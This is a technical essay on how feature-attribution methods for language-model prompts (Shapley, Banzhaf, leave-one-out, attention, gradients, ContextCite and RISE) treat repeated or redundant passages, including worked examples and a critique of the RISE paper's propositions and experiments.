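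Repeating a passage so that it appears k times multiplies its total Banzhaf score by k/2ᵏ⁻¹, however its content interacts with the rest of the prompt. A copy can add something only to sets that contain none of the other k − 1 copies. These make up 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of all sets, and the copy's average contribution to them equals the passage's Banzhaf score before repetition.

The increase in the museum example also depends on what counts as a copy. If copies are units with interchangeable effects on v, the notice about repairs is also a copy of the Monday rule, and the Shapley total of all six passages is 1. The increase appears only when the passages are grouped by content. A reader who wants to know which of the two reasons the model relied on would naturally group them this way, and the five-to-one split misleads that reader.

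Kumar and colleagues warn that two audits of effectively the same model can produce different scores when its inputs include a sensitive feature and a harmless-looking one that is perfectly correlated with it. The scores depend on whether the auditors treat the second feature as a separate input. Their paper discusses a remedy by Frye and colleagues, which averages only over certain orders, such as those in which an original precedes its copy. The copy then scores zero, and according to Kumar and colleagues the other scores stay as they were before the duplication. This is true if the copy always comes last. But if all orders with the original before its copy count equally, the original still precedes B in two orders out of three, and the group total is the same as under the ordinary Shapley value. The restriction then gives all of the group's credit to the original, as the verdict on the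 café directions does, but doesn't keep the group's total constant when the copy is added.

All these shifts come from reduced prompts, because the full prompt produces the same answer with one copy as with five. In a related objection to the Shapley axioms, Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that most subsets of features make poor predictive models, so it is unclear why a score should depend on them. The objection has some force for prompts, since hardly anyone would send a model one retrieved passage without the question. But a leave-one-out score, which avoids small subsets, cannot distinguish a repeated fact from an irrelevant one.

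### What happens as copies accumulate

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove a general theorem about players who copy their own data and enter a cooperative game under several identities to collect a larger payoff. The theorem assumes diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that a player adds at least as much to a set S as to any larger set that contains S. It also assumes that a replica adds nothing to a set that already contains the original or another replica.

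Under these assumptions, the Shapley total of the replicating player never falls as replicas accumulate, and it converges to v({i}), the player's value alone, which with v(∅) = 0 is the standalone score of a single copy. The Banzhaf and leave-one-out totals never exceed the original score, and both converge to zero. Han and colleagues call a rule replication robust if copying never raises a player's total above its original score, which is the no-increase condition with the original as the baseline. The Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores are robust in this sense, but the Shapley value isn't.

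The Shapley total moves towards v({i}) as copies are added because the first copy tends to come earlier in a random order. Each other unit has a 1/(k+1) chance of coming before all k copies. With nine other units, an average of 4.5 precede a single original, but only 1.5 precede the first of five copies. With enough copies, one of them almost always comes before every other unit and is credited with the value of the content by itself.

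In the paper's example, a player adds 3 alone, 2 on average when one of two other players is present, and 1 when both are. The Shapley total is 2 for the original and 7/3 after one replication. The same formula gives 8/3 for five copies and approaches 3 as the number of copies grows, with each replication adding less than the one before. The Banzhaf total is 2 with one or two copies and drops to 0.63 with five. The leave-one-out total is 1 for the original and 0 once there is a second copy.

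Repeating a passage can raise its total Shapley value much more steeply when many other passages are also enough for the answer. Suppose a search returns twenty passages with different contents, each sufficient on its own. Each has a Shapley value of 1/20, or 5%. If one of them appears five times, its copies make up 5 of 24 interchangeable units, and their total is about 21%. That is about 4.2 times the original value, close to the fivefold increase in the number of copies.

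Prompts do not always show diminishing returns. The statements about Alice, Bob and Charlie violate this assumption. So do a passage and a question when both count as units, because the passage supports the answer only if the question is present. Part of the theorem still holds without diminishing returns. The proof of the limit uses only the assumption about replicas, so the Shapley total still converges to the standalone effect of a single copy. When the answer also needs B, that effect is zero, and the total falls toward zero as copies are added.

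Han and colleagues also cover near-copies, since real restatements rarely match the original perfectly. Suppose each near-copy adds as much as an exact copy would to a set containing none of the others, and at most a small amount ε to a set containing at least one. The group total for k near-copies then exceeds that for exact copies by at most kε. With five restatements and an ε of 0.02, the difference is at most 0.1.

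Han and colleagues also construct a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small sets so that replicating an item never raises its total score. It keeps symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom, but the scores can add up to less than v(N). A score that falls under replication suits their aim of removing the incentive to copy, but it works less well as an explanation. For example, if an instruction fully determines the output, a Banzhaf total of 0.31 for its five copies understates its role.

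### Attention

Attention scores inflate the credit given to repeated text because each copy adds to the text's share of the total weight. An attention head assigns a positive raw weight to every earlier token and divides these weights by their sum, so they add up to 1. Suppose a head gives a raw weight of 1 to each copy of an instruction and a total of 9 to everything else. With one copy, the instruction receives 10% of the attention. With k copies, it receives k/(k + 9), which is 18% for two, 25% for three and 36% for five.

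With five copies of the instruction, each copy's share of attention falls from 10% to 7% because attention is also divided among the other copies. Their combined share therefore grows 3.6-fold rather than fivefold. The growth is closer to fivefold when the instruction makes up a small part of the prompt. For example, if everything else has a raw weight of 999, the combined share rises from 0.1% to almost 0.5%. These figures assume that all copies get equal raw weights and that the other weights stay the same, which may not hold in a real attention head.

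The 36% would correctly describe the head, which does draw more of its input from the instruction. It is misleading only as a claim about the output, which may not have changed. An attention score therefore inflates credit in the way Sengupta and colleagues describe, though it is not a marginal score in either sense.

### Gradients

Gradient scores tend to shrink when text is repeated. Language models compute the probability P of a one-token answer from values called logits. When the answer's logit rises slightly, log P rises by 1 − P times as much. If P is already 0.99 after repetition, log P rises by only 1% as much as the logit, so a small change to any unit tends to have little effect on log P.

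Suppose the log-odds of the answer, log(P/(1 − P)), are −2 without the instruction and each copy adds 4. P is then 0.12 with no copies, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with two. If the strength of a copy's embedding varies from 0 to 1 and the log-odds rise in proportion, each copy's gradient × input score is 4(1 − P). A single copy scores 0.48, but each of two copies scores about 0.01, and each of three scores almost zero. The group total satisfies the no-increase condition here, but only because P is already high.

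Many tools divide the scores by their sum before displaying them, which can reverse the result. Suppose another unit also adds 4 to the log-odds. Every score contains the same factor 1 − P, so the division cancels it. The repeated instruction's share rises from one half with one copy to five sixths with five, even though all the raw scores fall towards zero.

Integrated gradients, a variant that averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual one, largely avoids the loss at saturation. Its scores add up to the difference in output between the two inputs. If only the copies affect the output and the model treats them alike, each copy gets an equal share of this difference, as it does under the Shapley value.

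### Linear fits and ContextCite

*ContextCite* scores sources, such as sentences, by regression. It creates many versions of the context, each with a random selection of the sources. *AttriBoT* (2024), a paper on fast approximations to leave-one-out scores, describes the method as keeping each source independently with probability p. One pass through the language model then gives the probability P of the original response for each version. ContextCite converts P to the logit scale, log(P/(1 − P)), and fits a linear model that predicts the result from which sources are present. Each source's score is its weight in this linear model.

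*AttriBoT* describes these weights as approximations to leave-one-out scores. With repeated text, that can be far off. Because the selections are independent, an ordinary least-squares fit with enough samples gives source i the weight

wᵢ = E[v | i present] − E[v | i absent].

Here E is the average over the random selections of the other sources. If p is 1/2, every subset of the others is equally likely, and this difference is the Banzhaf value. When there are two copies and either one alone is enough, the fit gives each copy 0.5, whereas leave-one-out gives each 0.

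The scores also depend on p. In the example with k copies and nothing else, a copy makes a difference only if all the others are absent, so its weight is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. With five copies, the group total is 3.3 for p = 0.1, 0.31 for p = 0.5 and 0.0005 for p = 0.9. The fit approaches the standalone score as p approaches 0, and leave-one-out as p approaches 1. Changing p alone can therefore make the same repetition look like strong inflation or an almost complete loss of credit.

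The equivalence with Banzhaf values assumes that the linear model is fitted to v itself, but ContextCite fits it to the logit of a probability, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a more natural target for a linear model. With p = 1/2 and no penalty, the weights are therefore Banzhaf values of the logit. This makes little difference if the probability takes only two values, say 0.1 without the instruction and 0.9 with any number of copies, because switching to logits multiplies all the weights by the same constant. It matters a great deal if each copy makes the model slightly more certain. An increase from 0.99 to 0.999 is negligible in probability, but in logits it is as large as an increase from 0.5 to 0.91.

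In the illustration for gradients, each copy added 4 to the log-odds (the logit). On that scale, every copy scores 4 under all four removal-based rules, so the total for five copies is 20. On the probability scale, the Shapley total rises only from 0.76 to 0.88. Scores based on added values can therefore still produce the factor of five if v keeps rising with every copy on the scale the method uses. The copies then do not satisfy the equation that defines them, even though the output text never changes.

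ContextCite also uses LASSO instead of ordinary least squares. LASSO is a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets small ones to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this choice by noting that a model often relies on only a few sources, so the fit can succeed with fewer samples than there are sources. LASSO has a reputation for arbitrarily picking one of several correlated variables. That problem is milder here because the variables record which sources are present, and each copy of a repeated text is randomly included or left out independently of the other.

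The penalty can still reduce the weights of repeated content to zero. With p = 1/2 and many samples, it moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. In the software that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, their penalty of 0.01 shifts each weight by 0.04 if the fit codes presence as 1 and absence as 0. The instruction that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the logit by 4.4. With five copies of it, each weight is 0.27 before the penalty and 0.23 after. With eight copies, each weight would be 0.034 before the penalty, which is less than the shift of 0.04, so the penalty sets them all to zero.

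Small samples can also miss the effect of a repeated instruction. With five copies and p = 1/2, only one in 32 reduced contexts lacks every copy on average, so a sample of 32 has a 36% chance of containing no such context. If one copy is enough for the instruction to take effect, a sample without such a context contains no evidence that the instruction matters, and every copy scores zero.

Repetition may even affect the evidence for sparsity, the claim that few sources matter for a typical statement. *ContextCite* supports this claim by analysing Llama-3-8B's responses to 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, one of news articles and one of questions. It removes each source individually and counts it as relevant if the statement's probability changes by a factor of at least two. If two sentences in a context state the same fact and either is enough to support the statement, this leave-one-out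 test finds neither relevant, so a statement that depends entirely on that fact can appear to have no relevant source.

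## RISE: scoring what a unit adds to the rest of the context

RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), the method of Sengupta and colleagues, measures how much information a unit adds about the output when all the other units are already known. It is designed to give repeated facts a score of zero, which leave-one-out does only as a side effect.

### The score

Let C₁, …, C_m be the units in a prompt, T the output, and C₋ᵢ all units except Cᵢ. RISE expresses uncertainty as entropy, H, which is −Σ p log₂ p for a variable whose possible values have probabilities p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is already certain has an entropy of zero. The raw score of a unit is its conditional mutual information with the output:

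Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ) = H(T | C₋ᵢ) − H(T | C)

H(T | C₋ᵢ) is the average uncertainty about the output for someone who knows every unit but Cᵢ, and H(T | C) is what remains after that person learns Cᵢ as well. To make units comparable, Sengupta and colleagues divide each raw score by the sum of all of them:

RISE(Cᵢ) = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + … + Δ_m + ε)

The constant ε is tiny, for instance 10⁻¹², and only prevents division by zero.

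RISE's raw score is itself a leave-one-out score, although the paper contrasts RISE with perturbation methods. Let v(S) = I(C_S; T) be the information that the units in S jointly give about the output. Then Δᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}). RISE differs from perturbation methods in its value function, which averages over many prompts and outputs instead of describing one answer to one prompt. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues, 2026) uses the same leave-one-out score to compare the search programs that supply passages to language models, and defines Shapley values from the same v.

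T can be a sampled token, a longer piece of generated text or the whole next-token distribution, which is the paper's primary choice. If T is literally the distribution, the score no longer serves its purpose. The distribution is a fixed function of the prompt, and almost any change of wording shifts some probability slightly, so someone who saw the exact distribution could work out the wording of Cᵢ. The raw score would then equal H(Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), the unpredictability of the unit's text, and a random order number that moves one probability by a millionth would count in full. A sampled token or text avoids this problem, so from here on T means the model's actual output.

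Raw scores are never negative. Sengupta and colleagues prove this by rewriting Δᵢ as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here, the two are the output's distribution for someone who knows Cᵢ and its distribution for someone who does not. The divergence doesn't show whether knowing Cᵢ makes the output more or less likely, so a unit that counts against the output can score as highly as one that supports it. In the café story, C gets a positive score if C's advice sometimes persuades walkers to take the second right, even though C advised against the left turn that the walker took this time.

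### Two claims that contradict each other

The paper makes three main claims about redundant units. Lemma 1, which follows directly from the definition, states that a unit scores zero if it is statistically independent of the output given the other units. Corollary 1 states that two exact duplicates both score zero, because knowing one means knowing the other. Proposition 1 states that adding a redundant unit does not change the RISE score of any original unit. The paper gives no proof of Proposition 1, and a small example shows that it conflicts with Corollary 1.

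Suppose a company's prompts contain two instructions. C₁ sets the language of the answer, English or French, and C₂ sets its format, a list or a paragraph. Each prompt's language and format are chosen independently and with equal probability, and the model always follows both instructions. T records the language and format of the answer, so it consists of two independent bits. Knowing only C₂ leaves one bit of uncertainty, about the language, so Δ₁ is 1 bit. Δ₂ is also 1 bit, and each instruction has a RISE score of 1/2.

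Now the company adds a copy of C₁ to every prompt. C₁ and C₂ already determine the output, so the copy is redundant and Proposition 1 should apply.

| | C₁ | Copy of C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score before copying | 1 bit | – | 1 bit |
| RISE score before copying | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| Raw score after copying | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| RISE score after copying | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RISE score after copying, by Proposition 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

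C₁'s raw score falls to zero because the copy supplies the same bit. C₂ keeps its raw score, but its RISE score doubles because the sum in the denominator has halved. The raw scores therefore meet three of the five conditions on repetition: no increase, zero for each copy, and unchanged scores for other units. Dividing by the sum breaks the condition on other units.

The division can also make a trivial unit account for the whole explanation. If the format instruction carried only 0.01 bits, copying the language instruction would raise the format instruction's share from 1% to 100%. Sengupta and colleagues report cases in which the sum is close to zero, but that helps here only if they count 0.01 as close to zero.

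In the paper's own café example, the scores differ from the intended ones. If B always repeats A, each adds nothing for someone who has heard the other, so both score zero. If C's advice never affects the walker, C also scores zero, and nobody is credited with the left turn. Crediting A but not B would require scoring A before B has spoken and B afterwards.

The chain rule for mutual information shows when Proposition 1 holds. Let C′ be the new unit. The information that Cᵢ and C′ jointly add to the other units is the same whichever of them comes first:

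I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ) + I(C′; T | C) = I(C′; T | C₋ᵢ) + I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ, C′)

Because C′ is redundant, I(C′; T | C) is zero, and therefore

I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ, C′) = I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ) − I(C′; T | C₋ᵢ).

Adding C′ lowers each original unit's raw score by exactly as much as C′ could supply in that unit's absence. An irrelevant remark about the weather could supply nothing, so Proposition 1 holds for it. But a copy of a unit could supply everything the unit does, so the proposition fails for the kind of redundancy that motivated it, except in special cases where all raw scores shrink by the same factor.

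Partial overlap causes a smaller loss of the same kind. Suppose two neighbouring passages contain two facts each and share one of them. If each fact is an independent bit and the output repeats all three, each passage scores 1 bit for the fact only it contains. The raw scores add up to 2 bits, although the output carries 3, because neither passage is credited with the shared fact.

Corollary 1 also holds whatever the model does with the copies, because its proof uses only the fact that the two texts are always identical. Suppose a model obeys an instruction half the time when the instruction appears once and always when it appears twice. If every prompt contains the instruction twice, both copies score zero, although deleting either would change the model's behaviour.

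### At most one, or both

Sengupta and colleagues also describe a selector that shortens prompts. It always keeps a window W of recent units and adds the K older units with the highest values of I(Cᵢ; T | W). They conclude that RISE "attributes importance to at most one" of two units that convey the same information. This differs from Corollary 1, under which neither unit receives credit.

It doesn't describe the selector either, because the selector's score conditions only on W. If both copies are outside W, each gets full credit. Suppose W contains only the user's question, and the format instruction carries half a bit because only 11% of prompts ask for a list. The language instruction and its copy carry 1 bit each, so a selector with K = 2 keeps both copies and drops the format instruction. A selector that chose units one at a time, conditioning each choice on the units already chosen,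 would credit only one copy, and which one would depend on how it broke the tie.

Deleting one copy before scoring restores the other's credit, since nothing else in the prompt now supplies the language. Proposition 2 in the paper's appendix states that redundant units still score zero after selection, but it excludes this case by assuming that the selector either drops a redundant unit or keeps whatever made that unit redundant. The excluded case produces the café verdict, because A gets the credit once B is deleted.

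### Scoring all copies together

The appendix contains a better remedy, a score for a whole group g of units:

Φ_g = I(C_g; T | C₋g)

Here C_g is all the units in the group and C₋g is all the units outside it. If the group consists of every copy of C₁, it contains the same information as C₁ alone, so in the example Φ_g is 1 bit for any number of copies. The format instruction, C₂, also stays at 1 bit, because extra copies of the language instruction add no information. Dividing by the sum now gives the group and C₂ 1/2 each, however many copies there are.

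The remedy requires someone to find every copy. If the prompt contains five copies and the group includes only four, the fifth still specifies the language, so the group's score falls from 1 bit to zero. Including an unrelated unit by mistake does less damage, because the group then gets credit for what both contents contribute together, which would be 2 bits for the language and format instructions.

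Sengupta and colleagues introduce this score in Lemma 5, which says that a group scores at least as high as any of its members. The lemma is true, but its proof contains an error that matters for copies. The proof assumes that the rest of the group reveals nothing more about the output to someone who knows Cᵢ and the units outside the group. Exact copies satisfy this assumption, and it correctly implies that

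Φ_g = I(Cᵢ; T | C₋g).

The proof then equates the right-hand side with the member's raw score, I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ), on the grounds that knowing the rest of the group does not change what Cᵢ reveals. But for exact copies of the language instruction, I(Cᵢ; T | C₋g) is 1 bit and I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ) is zero. Proposition 1 seems to rest on the same confusion. A copy adds nothing once the original is known, but that doesn't mean the original still adds something once the copy is known.

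The lemma does not need this step, or any assumption about the group. By the chain rule, Φ_g is the sum of what each member adds when the members are revealed one at a time, in any order. If Cᵢ comes last, its term is I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ), which is its raw score. No other term is negative, so the group's score is at least that high. This inequality holds for every distribution, although the paper says it is not universal without further structure.

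### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The conditional score gives nothing to copies but full credit to units that work only in combination. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, supply a framework, partial information decomposition, that explains both. For two units, it splits the information about the output into four parts. U₁ is unique to C₁, and U₂ is unique to C₂. The redundant part, Red, is available from either unit alone, while the synergistic part, Syn, is available only from both together. The parts satisfy three equations:

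I(C₁; T) = U₁ + Red

I(C₂; T) = U₂ + Red

I(C₁, C₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + Red + Syn

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives the conditional score of C₁:

I(C₁; T | C₂) = U₁ + Syn

Redundant information drops out, which is why copies score zero. Synergistic information remains, even though neither unit provides it alone.

Exclusive-or, which equals 1 exactly when two bits differ, is the standard example of pure synergy. Suppose C₁ is either "Answer in English" or "Answer in French", and C₂ is either "Follow the previous instruction" or "Use the other language instead". All four combinations are equally likely. Neither unit alone gives any information about the language of the answer, since C₂ is equally likely to keep or reverse the choice in C₁. Together they determine the language, so the total information is 1 bit, all of it synergistic, and each unit's conditional score is 1 bit.

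The paper's name for the raw score, "Conditional Unique Dependence", is therefore misleading, because neither unit has any unique information here. The raw scores also count the synergistic bit twice, so they add up to 2 bits when the prompt provides only 1. With two copies, they add up to zero, though the prompt still provides 1 bit. Dividing the scores by their sum hides both discrepancies.

Three equations cannot determine four parts, so the decomposition needs a separate definition of redundancy. For each possible output, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the units give about it, then average over outputs. In the first example, where the output consists of two independent bits, C₁ and C₂ each give 1 bit about every output. The definition therefore counts 1 bit as redundant, even though one bit concerns the language and the other the format. Critics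 objected that the two units provide the same amount of information but not the same information. Some proposed an identity axiom instead, under which the redundancy in such a case equals the mutual information between the units, which is zero when they are independent.

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and reports no consensus. This disagreement doesn't affect RISE, because every approach that keeps the three equations gives the same sum of unique and synergistic information. All amounts in the table are in bits.

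| Case | Each unit alone | Red | Each unit's unique part | Syn | Conditional score, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, output repeats their content | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent bits, identity axiom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two independent bits, Williams and Beer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Reporting a unit's standalone information alongside its conditional score would make a score of zero much less ambiguous. A copy of an important instruction has 1 bit of standalone information and a conditional score of zero, whereas an irrelevant unit has zero for both. Zheng and colleagues use the difference between such numbers to compare pairs of retrieval programs. They find that programs that search a graph of connected facts are largely redundant with one another, while the keyword-matching program BM25 adds information the others lack.

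The difference is less informative than the two numbers, though, because it equals redundancy minus synergy. Williams and Beer construct a case with half a bit of each, where the difference is zero.

With more than two units, the conditional score of Cᵢ covers all information that no combination of the other units can supply. It doesn't distinguish information Cᵢ provides by itself from information it provides only together with other units. A full decomposition would separate the two, but for eight units and an output it already has more than 5 × 10²² parts. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, for three or more units, no decomposition can satisfy the axioms of Williams and Beer and the identity axiom while keeping every part non-negative.

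Liardi and colleagues note that most impossibility proofs in the field use the same example. This example also shows a further weakness of RISE. C₁ and C₂ are independent bits, C₃ is 1 exactly when they differ, and the output repeats all three. Any two units determine the third, so all three have a conditional score of zero, although the output carries 2 bits. A similar case could occur if a prompt states a company's revenue, costs and profit in separate units of the context and the model repeats the three figures.

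Grouping copies cannot fix this, because none of the three bits is a copy of another. Any two of them are statistically independent, so comparing units in pairs would find no redundancy. Shapley values computed from the same information would give each unit 2/3 of a bit, which adds up to the full 2 bits.

### A single prompt has no score

Mutual information is an average over possible outcomes, so it requires a probability distribution over prompts. In one fixed prompt, each unit has only one possible text, so its entropy is zero and so is every raw score. Sengupta and colleagues take their probabilities from the data-generating process together with the model, but this doesn't determine which collection of prompts a user should use to audit a particular prompt.

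The choice can change the scores even when the model stays the same. If 99% of the company's prompts ask for English instead of half of them, the entropy of the language instruction falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits, and its RISE score falls from 1/2 to about 7%. A safety instruction that appears in the same words in every prompt scores zero, even if the model would behave quite differently without it. Many deployed systems use such fixed instructions.

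Omitting units at random, as *ContextCite* does, can create a distribution around a single prompt. The variable for each unit then records whether it is present, not what it states, and copies no longer always appear together. Suppose each of k copies is present independently with probability 1/2 and the output shows whether at least one of them was. Each copy's conditional score in bits then equals its Banzhaf value, 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, because a copy again matters only when all the others are absent. Two copies score half a bit each, not zero as in Corollary 1. Whether RISE gives copies zero therefore depends on the distribution as well as the formula.

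Another option is to drop the average and score only the prompt at hand. The pointwise raw score is log₂ p(t | C) − log₂ p(t | C₋ᵢ), where t is the actual output. It can be negative, unlike its average. If contrary advice lowers the probability of a left turn from 0.95 to 0.90, the advice scores −0.08 bits. But p(t | C₋ᵢ) still depends on a distribution, because it averages over the texts that Cᵢ might have contained.

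Zheng and colleagues avoid this average in their pointwise formula by comparing the model's probability of the correct answer with and without the retrieved passages. Deleting text can give a different score from averaging over alternatives. If English and French are equally likely, the instruction to answer in French scores 1 bit by averaging, because it raises the probability of French from 1/2 to 1. With deletion, it scores 6.6 bits if the model would answer in French only 1% of the time without a language instruction. The deletion score is the leave-one-out score on a logarithmic scale.

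The averages are hard to estimate even with many prompts, because each score conditions on all the other units at once. In real text, a particular combination of other units may occur only once. The log then contains only one output for that combination, so an estimate from simple counts leaves no uncertainty for Cᵢ to reduce. An estimator therefore has to use data from similar prompts, and its result depends partly on how it measures similarity. Sengupta and colleagues allow nearest-neighbour, variational and kernel estimators, applied to numerical representations of the units. Zheng and colleagues train a predictive model to compare retrieval programs, after finding that a simpler formula based on normal distributions systematically underestimated the information.

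### What logs cannot separate

Sengupta and colleagues write that RISE does not have to rerun the language model for each unit when it has stored representations and output distributions. Monitoring therefore takes little compute, but the method is limited to the variation in the stored prompts.

Suppose a company has one template that says "Answer in French" and "Use metric measurements", and another that says "Answer in English" and "Use imperial measurements". The language and measurement instructions have different contents and affect the answer differently, but each perfectly predicts the other in the log. Both therefore have a conditional score of zero, and the score cannot distinguish them from two copies of the same instruction. No other analysis of this log alone could show whether the model follows the measurement instruction or infers the measurement system from the language.

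In *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, Behnam (2026) proves a related limit for agents that store memories and retrieve some of them for each task. The aim is to estimate each memory's Shapley value from a log of which memories the agent retrieved and whether it succeeded. In the simplest model, this value is the amount the memory adds to a baseline success rate. Most systems retrieve a fixed number of memories, k, for every task.

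With four memories and k = 2, the agent might retrieve each of the six possible pairs many times and succeed 60% of the time with every pair. The baseline could be 20%, with each memory adding 20 percentage points, or it could be 60%, with all four memories adding nothing. Both explanations predict the same outcome for every pair, so collecting more pairs can't distinguish them, but observing what happens with one memory and with three would. Behnam proves that when k is fixed, every memory's value stays undetermined however long the log is, even if the model allows for interactions between memories.

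A conditional score is uninformative here if each variable records whether the agent retrieved a particular memory. When k is 5, the memory being scored must have been in the prompt if four of the others were, and absent if five were. The other variables therefore always determine whether the agent retrieved this one, so every memory has a conditional score of zero, whatever its effect.

Retrieving a fixed number of memories is common. Behnam examined 55 configurations of 14 memory benchmarks and found no memory whose value could be determined from the log. Varying the number is necessary but may not be enough, because the top three memories for a question are also among its top five. On a pooled version of the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, logs from retrieving the top three, five or eight memories still determined the values of only 0.1% of memories. When the agent also filled part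 of each retrieval with relevant memories that it had rarely used, the share rose to 79.7%, but accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. On another dataset, LoCoMo, the same change raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

If the agent always retrieves certain memories together, the log can determine at most the sum of their values. Behnam proves that, in the model without interactions, merging such memories loses no value that the log determined before. This supports scoring copies as a group, but merging by retrieval history also joins unrelated memories if the agent always retrieved them together, and keeps near-duplicates apart if the agent retrieved them for different tasks.

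You reaches a similar conclusion about whole models. If the log records different models on different inputs, no amount of data can show whether one model does something the others can't. Showing this requires matched interventions, in which every model receives the same controlled inputs. The equivalent for the two templates is to run the model on a prompt that asks for French with imperial measurements, a combination missing from the log.

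## Testing invariance: the RISE experiments and what they show

The proofs about RISE concern an ideal score computed from known probabilities. Sengupta and colleagues test the method on actual prompts by adding repeated text and comparing the scores before and after. Their results don't show that RISE handles repetition better than simpler methods, and some contradict each other.

### The output-preserving test

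The test prompts come from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a stretch of the paragraph's text. Sengupta and colleagues divide each prompt into context units. They duplicate instructions, reword parts of the prompt, or reorder units and add passages that overlap with existing ones. An attribution method scores the units before and after the edit. The comparison counts only if the edit is output-preserving, meaning that the model's answer stays the same.

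"The same" means the same decoded answer or the same most likely next token. As Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?*, the probability of "yes" can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the answer. Sengupta and colleagues treat an unchanged answer as unchanged behaviour, and so conclude that any change in the scores must be a fault of the explanation. This doesn't follow, because the probabilities may have changed. If repeating an instruction raises the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 0.9, a method that gives the instruction more credit may be right, but it would count as unstable under this test.

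The filter also favours prompts on which the model gives one answer a very high probability, because nearly any edit will leave that answer unchanged. An edit is more likely to change the answer when two candidates have similar probabilities. Discarding the prompts where the answer changes leaves mostly prompts on which repetition has little effect, so a fair report would state how many prompts the filter removed.

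Most of the results come from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The appendix adds charts for OPT-125M, which is about the same size as the smallest GPT-2, and also mentions Mistral. GPT-2 and OPT-125M are tiny by 2026 standards. *RIFT* (2026), which scores the influence of single words, uses SQuAD with Qwen3-1.7B, a model more than ten times as large as OPT-125M. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated facts in long documents, includes OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

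GPT-2 and OPT-125M were not trained to follow instructions, which is a more serious problem than size. If a model ignores an instruction, the instruction's correct score is zero whether it appears once or five times, so duplicating it doesn't show how a method treats repeated content that affects the output.

### What the measures reward

Rank stability is Spearman's correlation between two rankings of the same n units:

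ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a unit's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

Suppose an instruction scores 0.5, a passage 0.3, the question 0.15 and a remark about the weather 0.05. The instruction is then repeated so that the prompt contains four copies. A rule that keeps the group total constant and divides it equally gives each copy 0.125. The original instruction drops from first to third among the four original units, and the rank correlation ρ is 0.4. A rule that gives every copy the full 0.5 quadruples the group total but leaves the ranking unchanged, so ρ is 1. Rank stability is therefore higher for the second rule, even though it produces the inflation that redundancy invariance is supposed to prevent.

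Top-5 overlap is the share of the five highest-scoring units that remain in the top five. One prompt whose scores appear in the paper has only five units, so its overlap would be 1 under any scoring rule. Adding one copy makes six units, and two random rankings of six units share 83% of their top five on average. If the other prompts are similarly short, the overlaps of 0.75 to 0.88 in the main results are close to what chance would produce.

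Dup-Split is the measure meant for repetition, and lower values are supposed to be better. The paper gives no formula for it, but says it captures whether credit "fragments across redundant copies or remains concentrated on a single representative unit". This suggests the formula is one minus the largest copy's share of the group's total credit. But Sengupta and colleagues also list growth in the credit on duplicates as a sign of failure, which suggests a different formula, the copies' share of all credit in the prompt.

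We can compare the two readings on the earlier example, where an instruction scores 0.6 and a passage scores 0.3. The instruction has 67% of the credit before one copy is added.

| Rule | Instruction, copy, passage | One minus largest share in the group | Copies' share of all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score per copy | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Constant group total, equal shares | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
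| All credit to one copy | 0.6, 0, 0.3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Zero for each copy | 0, 0, 0.3 | Undefined | 0 |

On the first reading, a rule that doubles the group total looks no worse than one that keeps it constant, because both divide the credit evenly. The second reading distinguishes the two rules, but it also gives the best possible result to a rule that assigns no importance to the instruction, even if the output depends on that instruction.

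Sengupta and colleagues use two further measures for overlapping passages. SplitIndex is high when a method spreads credit across the overlapping passages. The removal gap, which they call the faithfulness gap, tests whether highly ranked units matter to the model. They measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls when they delete the two highest-scoring units, then subtract how far it falls when they delete the two lowest-scoring units.

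### Results for repeated and reworded prompts

The main comparison uses 20 SQuAD examples. The appendix reports RISE separately for each type of edit.

| | Rank stability | Top-5 overlap | Dup-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| RISE, appendix, duplication | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| RISE, appendix, rewording | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
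| RISE, appendix, reordering | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

According to the paper, RISE's lower Dup-Split shows that it suppresses redundancy better than the baselines. In the main comparison, however, RISE has a lower Dup-Split only than perturbation. Attention's is 0.29, well below RISE's 0.50, although Sengupta and colleagues criticize attention for giving repeated text too much credit. Swapped rows are unlikely to explain this discrepancy, because the stability column matches the text, which describes RISE as less stable than the baselines and perturbation as highly stable.

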